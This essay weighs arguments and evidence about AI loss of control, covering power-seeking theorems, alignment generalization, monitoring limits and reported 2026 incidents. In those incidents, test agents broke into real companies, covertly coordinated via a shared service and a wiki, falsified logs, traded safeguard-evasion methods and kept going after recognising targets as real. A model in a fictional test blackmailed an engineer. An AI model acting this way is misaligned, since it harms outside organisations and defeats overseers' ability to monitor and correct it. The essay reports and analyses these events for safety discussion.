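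Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current AI systems whose write-ups convince reviewers that the systems have accomplished things they haven't. This occasionally works even on an AI reviewer explicitly told to look for that exact type of cheating. When the systems launch their own reviewers, they sometimes give them instructions that lead to gentler reviews. The essay tentatively attributes this behavior to a general learned tendency to downplay issues, which would be much worse in a system that runs safety tests than in a coding assistant.

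Even extensive testing may not expose these tendencies, because a test only shows how an agent behaves during the test, and agents can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but had become very good at recognizing when someone was testing it. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" on the evidence they reviewed, but that evidence only covered models up to mid-2025.

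*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can safely train and test an AI only in situations where it couldn't succeed, so they need its good behavior to carry over to situations where it could. They can't check this by putting the AI in a position to take over the world. Even without any deception, an AI might behave perfectly in every safe situation because the situations in which it would behave differently have never come up.

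### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think developers have much better tools for controlling AI than this argument assumes. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, as Steven Byrnes notes in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Their main reason is that developers can use white-box optimization. For every weight in the network, the training software calculates which small change would make the desired output more likely, then makes all the changes at once. A parent can only praise or scold a child, whereas a developer can alter the network directly, choose everything it learns from, restore an earlier version, and run the same test thousands of times. Commenting on Byrnes's reply, Belrose says the argument doesn't require future AI to resemble today's language models, only that developers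 still align AI by some kind of white-box optimization.

White-box access to AIs is a good answer to one popular argument for pessimism. MIRI points out that natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which helped them do so only until people invented junk food. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* defends the comparison by arguing that evolution had white-box access to our design too. That stretches the term, because evolution worked through random mutations and differences in who had children, and no process calculated which change to a brain would improve a particular decision.

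Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that having a network's weights is far from understanding them. This is true, but Pope answered in a comment on the piece that the objection misses the point, because white-box optimization controls a network better than black-box methods do, even if the person using it doesn't understand how the network works inside.

White-box optimization pushes a network toward whatever the developers measure. If an agent behaves well in every case they measure because it recognizes the tests, the optimization has nothing to correct. The developers could then be fully able to change the agent without knowing that it needs changing. *Some quick thoughts* also asks why people's success in controlling systems weaker than themselves should carry over to much stronger ones. The fact that control has worked so far only partly answers that question.

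Developers could get around the measurement problem if they could read an agent's goals directly from its network. Interpretability researchers have tried to do this for years, with real but limited success. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward narrower, practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has made a similar shift.

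One of Lindsey's reasons is that an easier way of checking models, reading the reasoning they often write out before they answer, may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes Belrose and Pope's position harder to defend than it was in 2023, because the tools for changing models still work but one of the best ways of finding out what to change is becoming less reliable.

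### How far good training carries over

Experiments can partly establish whether training generalizes, meaning whether its effects carry over to situations unlike the training cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the AI could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases on average.

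Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Using examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

Then they tried examples in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples worked as well as the best of the earlier datasets, with a twenty-eighth as much data. It also did better in a broader audit of the model's behavior, whereas training on dilemmas faced by the AI had not reduced misalignment on audits that differed from the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude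 Opus 4.5. Its test scores may therefore reflect both practice for this kind of test and an ability to recognize that it was being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the bad behavior arose because Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar role as an agent the model fell back on the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about AI. The model seems to have treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and responded as a character in it would. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar training on constitution documents still helped after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

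These encouraging results support Belrose and Pope's view that developers can shape an AI's character. Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) also supports it. The paper found that two models can learn different values from the same final alignment training, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. This gives developers another way to shape a model, but it also means that good examples in the final stage don't alone determine which values a model learns.

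OpenAI got a more discouraging result from a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models that had trained on documents about aligned AI and those that had trained on documents about misaligned AI showed no substantial difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so neither result refutes the other, but it is too early to rely heavily on a safety method that worked at one company and failed at the other.

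Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment, in which Claude worked on its own to fix 10 categories of alignment failure in other models. It improved their scores on the target benchmarks in all 10 categories without making the models less capable. This could greatly speed up the repair of known faults, but there are no benchmarks for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

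In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger takes a similar view of alignment as a whole in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He remains very worried about future models, although he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and thinks it would be a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus or a median human would want on full reflection.

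The premise is only that training *can* leave an agent with unintended goals that testing misses. The evidence supports that premise, but doesn't show that training will usually do this, let alone that the goals will usually be dangerous.

### Why so many goals favor power

MIRI illustrates instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals, with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way is an obstacle to that goal, just as a wall is. The ball stops moving if people switch the AI off, and probably also if they give it a new goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent both. More money, computers and influence would help it deal with whatever else might go wrong. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to develop a cancer drug or meet a quarterly sales target.

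A little algebra shows how much this proves. Let *V* be the value the agent places on reaching its goal. Let *p* be its probability of reaching the goal if it keeps running, and *q* the probability if people shut it down. Let *r* be the probability that resisting shutdown would work, and *C* the cost of trying, including any value the agent places on obeying people. Resistance then pays when

*r* × (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

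For almost any goal, *p* is greater than *q*, so the left side is positive whenever resistance has some chance of working. Instrumental convergence strictly establishes only this. Whether an agent resists depends on the other terms, and an agent too weak to succeed would have no reason to try.

*Teaching Claude Why* contains examples of a model choosing to resist shutdown and of a model choosing to accept it. In one fictional test, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests learned that an employee named Kyle was going to wipe it. It reasoned in writing that decommissioning would end its ability to serve the goal, so it should use Kyle's affair as leverage. After training on ethical advice, a model in the same scenario considered blackmail, called it manipulative and unethical, and chose to comply. Shutdown would still frustrate its goal, but the training had given it much stronger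 motives not to resist. Other motives can therefore outweigh a general reason to resist correction, provided that the training behind them generalizes.

The best-known mathematical version of the idea is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function scores each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total. They define a state's power as, roughly, the average total an optimal agent could earn from there across many different reward functions.

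In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. It cares only about which final state it reaches, and each state has a different score. Across all the ways of assigning the four scores to the states, the "off" state gets the highest score in a quarter of cases, so staying on is optimal in the other three-quarters. If an agent that stayed on could choose among 99 final states, staying on would be optimal in 99% of cases.

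The general theorem applies when one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of every option another action leads to. In that case, at least as many shuffled versions of any reward function favor the first action as favor the second. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends results of this kind to many decision-makers that don't act optimally.

The mathematics is sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems fall short of what the argument for catastrophe needs, which is agents that would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own. Keeping options open is a very modest kind of power. Carrying a spare house key gives someone more power in this sense without making them a threat.

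The theorems also give every shuffled reward function equal weight, but training doesn't choose goals at random. Developers select strongly for goals that are useful to them. If they succeed, it hardly matters what most possible goals would favor. Even if they fail, the resulting goal may still be much closer to what they wanted than a random one would be. The small example also contains no other people who might punish the agent for refusing to switch off or reward it for being trustworthy.

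Amodei similarly objects that pessimists mistake this vague conceptual argument for a proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. He does worry about a more modest version, which doesn't require a general drive for power. AI systems develop many strange behaviors for many reasons, and he expects some of these to be coherent and persistent, and some of those to be destructive. An AI might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else, or take a moral principle so far that it exterminates humanity for eating animals.

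The more convincing version of the argument involves an AI with a strange destructive aim. Instrumental convergence still applies, because such an AI would have reason to stay switched on until it had finished. The experimental evidence for self-preservation is thin. Uuk and colleagues rate it as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They also stress that poor results on weak models can't disconfirm a theory about stronger ones. A milder form of the problem has already appeared outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributes real security incidents to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

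### Outmatching the people in charge

An agent that resists correction isn't a catastrophe if people can correct it anyway, as they usually do with software. The argument includes four reasons why they might fail.

A misaligned AI might become uncontrollable because of its speed, the number of its copies and their ability to coordinate. An AI that works 50 times as fast as a person could do almost a year's work in the week people might take to arrange a meeting about it. Amodei imagines the copies as 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. Copies of one model may share the same goals, so they could divide up a plan without negotiating over who gets what.

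The fourth is self-improvement. If AI gets good enough at AI research, it can build a better AI researcher, which builds a better one still. MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at human ability. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go is unusually suited to fast learning because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play itself millions of times, whereas nobody can run a clinical trial or a war millions of times in three days.

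Skeptics reply that the returns to intelligence diminish. Research gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research gets harder in the same way, self-improvement might slow down and eventually stop.

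It might, but diminishing returns alone don't guarantee it. Let *R* be all the research done so far and suppose that the quality of AI software is *R*ᵏ, so that *k* measures how many times quality doubles when total research doubles. Once AI does the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to the quality of the AI:

d*R*/d*t* ∝ *R*ᵏ.

Each doubling takes longer than the last if *k* is below 1, and less time if *k* is above 1, in which case progress explodes until something outside the equation stops it. For any positive *k*, a fixed team of human researchers would make slower progress as the easy ideas ran out, so these diminishing returns are compatible with both outcomes. The equation leaves out experiments and new chips, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion early.

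Diminishing returns to intelligence could also limit what an AI can do. A genius has no advantage over a sensible child at tic-tac-toe, and extra intelligence may not help with some real problems either. But even an AI with limited abilities can escape correction if it is better at avoiding correction than people are at imposing it.

Many AIs working together could check one another and report misbehavior. This should help a good deal when the systems have different faults, but copies of one model share the same faults and so provide little independent checking. Redwood Research's examples also show that AI reviewers can miss cheating even when instructed to look for it. Agents may also cooperate when they shouldn't. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite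 restrictions on doing so.

According to *Returning to ARC*, even optimists typically expect monitoring to break down eventually, when people can't recognize malicious behavior even after another AI points it out. Nobody knows when that would happen, and the essay argues that different safeguards would probably fail at around the same time. If so, five layers of protection might be little better than one against a sufficiently capable agent, however well they work against weaker ones.

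### Capability is not power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable AI system gains real-world power only when people and institutions choose to give it some. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without becoming a separate species. A bank doesn't give a brilliant new employee authority over its reserves on the first day, and it can treat a brilliant AI the same way. On this view, safety depends heavily on permissions, incentives and regulation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

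This is probably the best objection to the argument, because it doesn't require AI to be weak or alignment to be easy. It also fits how most technology has spread, slowly and with a lot of bureaucracy.

Critics answer that people will hand power to AI. dkalish argues in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will weaken the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A bank that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. An AI agent could also break into computers that nobody gave it access to, so restrictions on its access depend on the computer security that enforces them.

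The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that the original essay's account of how people would stay in control excludes superintelligent AI, a concept the essay's authors consider incoherent as usually described. MIRI's argument is almost entirely about superintelligent AI. Someone could therefore accept the comparison with electricity and still worry about a system to which it doesn't apply.

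Narayanan has since stated the exception more explicitly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, although he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September 2026, he and Kapoor presented their reading of recent loss-of-control incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The disagreement has narrowed to whether self-improvement would break the pattern of earlier technologies, and whether institutions would keep working if it did.

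### Where physical action comes in

The premises about capable agents and unintended goals include no claims about physical action. A program could acquire the wrong goal in training and pass every test without taking any physical action.

Instrumental convergence is almost no help in estimating *r*, the probability that an agent's resistance to shutdown would succeed. An agent can have a reason to resist even if it would fail, just as a prisoner can have a reason to escape from a secure cell. The value of *r* depends on what people can do in response and how the agent could stop them. If people can always go to the building and cut the power, *r* may be too small for resistance to be worth attempting.

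Of the argument's premises, the claim that AI agents could outmatch people depends most on physical action, though parts of it don't. Software can coordinate, hide or copy itself to another server entirely by digital means, and some self-improvement needs only better code. But more copies eventually need more chips and electricity, and speed helps an agent less when it has to wait for a delivery. To stay out of human control permanently, an agent would also have to stop people from unplugging or destroying the machines it runs on. Someone who believes that power requires physical means, and that software can't get them, can therefore accept the first three premises and expect many misaligned agents, but not expect any of them to outmatch people.

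## What have AI agents done so far?

In 2026, AI agents from four leading companies broke into other organisations' computers. All of them were taking cybersecurity tests, and nobody had told them to attack anything real. Before that, the evidence on loss of control came mostly from staged experiments and a few small accidents, such as the deleted database.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident took place between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products, and with a weaker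 tendency to refuse. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they shared a service for installing software and could leave each other messages in its folder names. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service, then got into Hugging Face's servers with the help of login credentials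 people had left exposed online.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

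Hugging Face's security team detected the intruders and stopped them without knowing whose they were. Many of the agents' test runs also ended on July 12, and the message board went fairly quiet the next day. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents only on July 20, after an alert about their attack on its own research systems. It then shut the test down, and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

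OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. On June 27, an alert led its staff to agents that were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the company cleaned up the service, which happened to wipe the board. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new one.

The agents seem mostly to have overreached on the task they were given, rather than pursued goals of their own. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described them as trying to steal the test's answers. METR, however, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly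 to learn how the grader worked. Hundreds of agents spent days breaking into the company, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own problem and began gathering access, credentials and information for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This roughly fits instrumental convergence, on a small scale, because more access would help with almost any of their tasks. Other agents recognized that they had no permission to attack an outside company and went ahead anyway.

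The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found that they succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors use, and that the agents were trying to fool the automated grader and rarely people.

One expert told Scientific American that the model "wasn't malicious" and was only doing what it was optimized to do. That is probably right, but not very reassuring, because the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on malice. OpenAI's investigation suggests that the optimization was a large part of the problem. During training, one agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. Instead, it found a way to copy the original and earned a high reward. This sort of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed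 to the main model, which is a real case of training producing a tendency that nobody intended.

The investigation also found that, in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its public products. Ordinary safeguards might therefore have prevented most of this behavior. But companies test their newest models with those safeguards off to find out what the models can do.

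### Doors that someone left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found that in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each time, the task was to capture a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had turned off its usual misuse filters and monitoring, although the models kept their safety training.

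Claude Opus 4.7 did the most harm. When it had trouble reaching its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, but this never led it to stop the attack. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

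Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It noted early on that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the environment was fake, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry's security removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

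In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the target as real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and none of the models tried to copy itself out of the test. The company considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That seems accurate for the research model but too lenient for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing the situation.

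Meta's case looks similar, though much less about it is public. On August 5 the company said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was also trying to capture a flag, and nothing public suggests that it had any other goal. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a source who said the model changed the victim's internal systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions how Meta came to authorize reduced safety guardrails for the test. WUWM (2026) reported a few days later that Meta wouldn't give more details of what the model did. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how the attack ended or whether the model had identified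 its target as real.

In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, during another test that Irregular ran. The models reportedly took no data (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Three of the four companies' incidents, those at Anthropic, Meta and Google, involved the same testing firm, Irregular. Irregular described Meta's incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). These three cases are better evidence of how agents behave when a test environment leaves them a way out than of how often agents escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through the barriers meant to contain them.

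### A wiki full of notes

OpenAI's agents had also been using DseWiki, a public German programming wiki that volunteers edit, as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents over about two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

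The agents used the wiki to cheat on tests, so here too they were overreaching on the tasks they had been given. They also exchanged methods for evading OpenAI's safeguards, which implies that at least some safeguards were active. The known harm is slight, mainly that the agents filled a volunteer site with messages its owners hadn't agreed to host. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed until late August, so it can't have been outsiders who stopped it. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and disclosed it, but it saw the wiki episode as another instance of a kind of misalignment it had already documented, according to SiliconANGLE.

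The agents left backup pages with names chosen so that the pages would survive if somebody deleted the wiki's pages in alphabetical order. This is more worrying than the size of the harm. It may be the closest any agent came in 2026 to resisting correction outside a laboratory, although the agents were protecting a place to swap answers, not themselves.

### Nineteen earlier studies

Incidents like these are poor experiments because nobody controlled the conditions. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 controlled studies and assessed how well each one showed that AI systems have any of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control.

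Three authors independently graded each study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity means that a test measures the right thing, such as real deception rather than a memorized answer. Content validity means that it covers the whole property. External validity means that the result would hold outside the experiment.

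A study with even one "insufficient" grade counted as "speculative" evidence. A study with mostly "caution" grades counted as "weakly plausible" evidence, or "weakly implausible" if it pointed against the property. To count as "highly" plausible or implausible, a study needed "reasonable" grades on at least two of the three kinds of validity. The studies of each property were then combined. Some studies covered several properties, so the counts below add up to more than 19.

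| Property | What it means | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing a wrong goal that did well in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
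| Reward hacking | Earning rewards in ways nobody intended | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to get something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". Like the separate verdicts, this grades the evidence and is not a probability, so a low grade doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely. They describe their result as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", and their evidence stops at mid-2025, well before any of the models in the 2026 incidents.

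The overall label only summarizes the separate verdicts. The paper doesn't calculate how the eight properties would work in combination, because nobody has a tested model of that, and it leaves out passive loss of control. It also selects studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking positive results. Even so, no study provided strong evidence that an AI system had any of the properties. The only study rated "highly" was evidence against situational awareness.

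The verdicts depend a good deal on how strict the graders are. Stricter grading would lower agency, goal misgeneralization, persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation to "speculative". More generous grading would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible" and move situational awareness from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

The most common weakness was external validity, on which no study earned a "reasonable" grade. Many experiments put a model in an artificial crisis with an obvious bad option, so the model may have been playing a role or solving a puzzle. The authors suspect that responsible researchers can never test the most dangerous properties much more realistically, because nobody should let an AI loose on real companies to see whether it attacks them.

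In 2026, several AI companies accidentally produced some of the evidence that the studies lacked. The review's main open question about reward hacking was whether models would do it without an experimenter setting it up. OpenAI's agents did it on a huge scale, against real servers, when OpenAI only wanted to measure their hacking skills. The incidents also strengthen the case for agency.

The incidents are mixed evidence of situational awareness. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, while the research model correctly recognized it as real, and OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about a grader they had misunderstood. The incidents add very little evidence about self-preservation.

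### How far abilities have moved since

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, before any of these incidents. It judged that current systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. It also called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous" (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

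*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could kill everyone: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents have since made some progress on all of these except resisting shutdown. They kept up a coordinated attack for days, tampered with records, communicated for weeks through channels that OpenAI had not approved, and got into another company's servers. The companies' accounts of the break-ins do not mention any agent trying to stop people from switching it off.

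The February judgment probably still holds in the sense the report intended, because people regained control each time without enormous effort or damage. But it was about the systems of early 2026, and newer models have shown considerable ability to hack real companies.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses simulated networks to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI cited these tests as a sign that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, multi-step attacks. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that such abilities also work against real systems. The agents in that incident had found new ways in without seeing the source code. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across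 several groups of its servers. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

The conditions favored the attackers, because the models ran with reduced safeguards and OpenAI let some of them do far more reasoning than its public products allow. But Hugging Face's defenders, both people and AI agents, caught the intruders. The attack shows that agents can break into a real company's systems, but not that they could keep their access once the defenders noticed.

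Self-replication matters more for lasting loss of control, because shutting down one copy of an AI achieves little if others are running elsewhere. To replicate, an AI has to copy its own weights to an outside computer, then get itself working there and keep going. There is little direct evidence on whether AIs can do this, and it is old. Of the two studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, one by Pan and colleagues found signs of the ability, while one by Black and colleagues tested many of the component tasks and found that models fell short. Neither tested the whole process under realistic conditions, in which an AI would have to find computing power, avoid detection and expand without human help.

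The 2026 incidents offer newer but indirect evidence. Agents took over servers, stole credentials and used other people's accounts for storage, all skills that would help an AI to spread. They also ran into ordinary obstacles. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money for the number, but all of them failed, so it used a free email provider. An agent that can't pay for a phone number is very unlikely to be able to rent a data center, although it might steal computing time on one.

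OpenAI's agents also showed that a group can persist without any member copying itself. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. But the group depended on OpenAI to keep launching new agents, which an escaped AI would have to do for itself. The question about self-copying that the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters identified as a crux therefore remains open.

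### Every known incident ended

Skeptics can reasonably point out that all of these incidents were digital and all of them ended. Nobody died, and no agent touched industrial machinery. The break-ins happened in tests with safeguards off, and the remedies were ordinary, such as revoking credentials, rebuilding servers and stopping the test. Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from its own cases. All of the incidents were contained, in the sense used earlier, even the alarming one in which 700 agents attacked a company together.

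Others find the same incidents worrying. They argue that the incidents ended easily because the agents were trying to pass a test and weren't trying to avoid being stopped, so the incidents are little evidence of how hard it would be to stop agents that resisted. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Veiga reports that Dario Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards.

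The worried side has the stronger argument here, but it doesn't establish that a catastrophe would follow. The incidents are strong evidence that developers can train capable agents with tendencies they didn't intend, and that such agents will sometimes do serious harm to finish a task. They provide almost no evidence about whether an agent could successfully resist shutdown, because none of the agents seriously tried. The incidents should have changed the mind of anyone who thought in 2025 that AI agents would never do anything like this, but they don't contradict the view that agents would misbehave and then lose to people with access to the power switch.

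Every known incident ended, but the list includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Nobody has found an agent still at large, and one that did much damage would be hard to miss, but a quieter one could evidently escape notice. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the break-ins, which Anthropic found only because it went looking, about three months after the first.

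## Does an AI need a body to take control?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face never touched a physical object, and they lost to defenders who could lock them out of the servers. Skeptics expect any misaligned AI, however intelligent, to lose in much the same way, because power depends on work that software can't do by itself, such as mining copper or guarding a building.

An AI probably doesn't need a body to escape control. To rule people or kill them all, it would need somebody or something to do physical work for it, and most of the disagreement is about how hard it would be to get that help.

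People who call the physical world a "barrier" may be making any of three claims:

- It prevents loss of control, because software alone can't put itself beyond people's reach.
- It prevents extinction, because software can't kill everyone.
- It slows events down enough for people to notice and react.

An argument can succeed for one of these and fail for the others.

### Lee's case for "physicalism"

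The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee made the skeptical case in a 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He calls his view "physicalism" and holds that keeping people firmly in control of the physical world may be the better way to prevent an AI takeover. He contrasts it with "singularism", the view that a superintelligent AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to. Lee finds it entirely plausible that AI will match human thinking, perhaps surpass it, and speed up its own development, so pointing to how intelligent AI has become doesn't refute his argument.

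It has five steps:

1. Power over the world takes labor, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence.
2. A rogue AI would start without control of any of these.
3. A new superweapon wouldn't make up for the lack, because building one takes a large organisation.
4. An AI couldn't win enough loyal helpers, and it couldn't do without people to maintain its data centers.
5. A takeover would therefore take decades, and people would have time to stop it.

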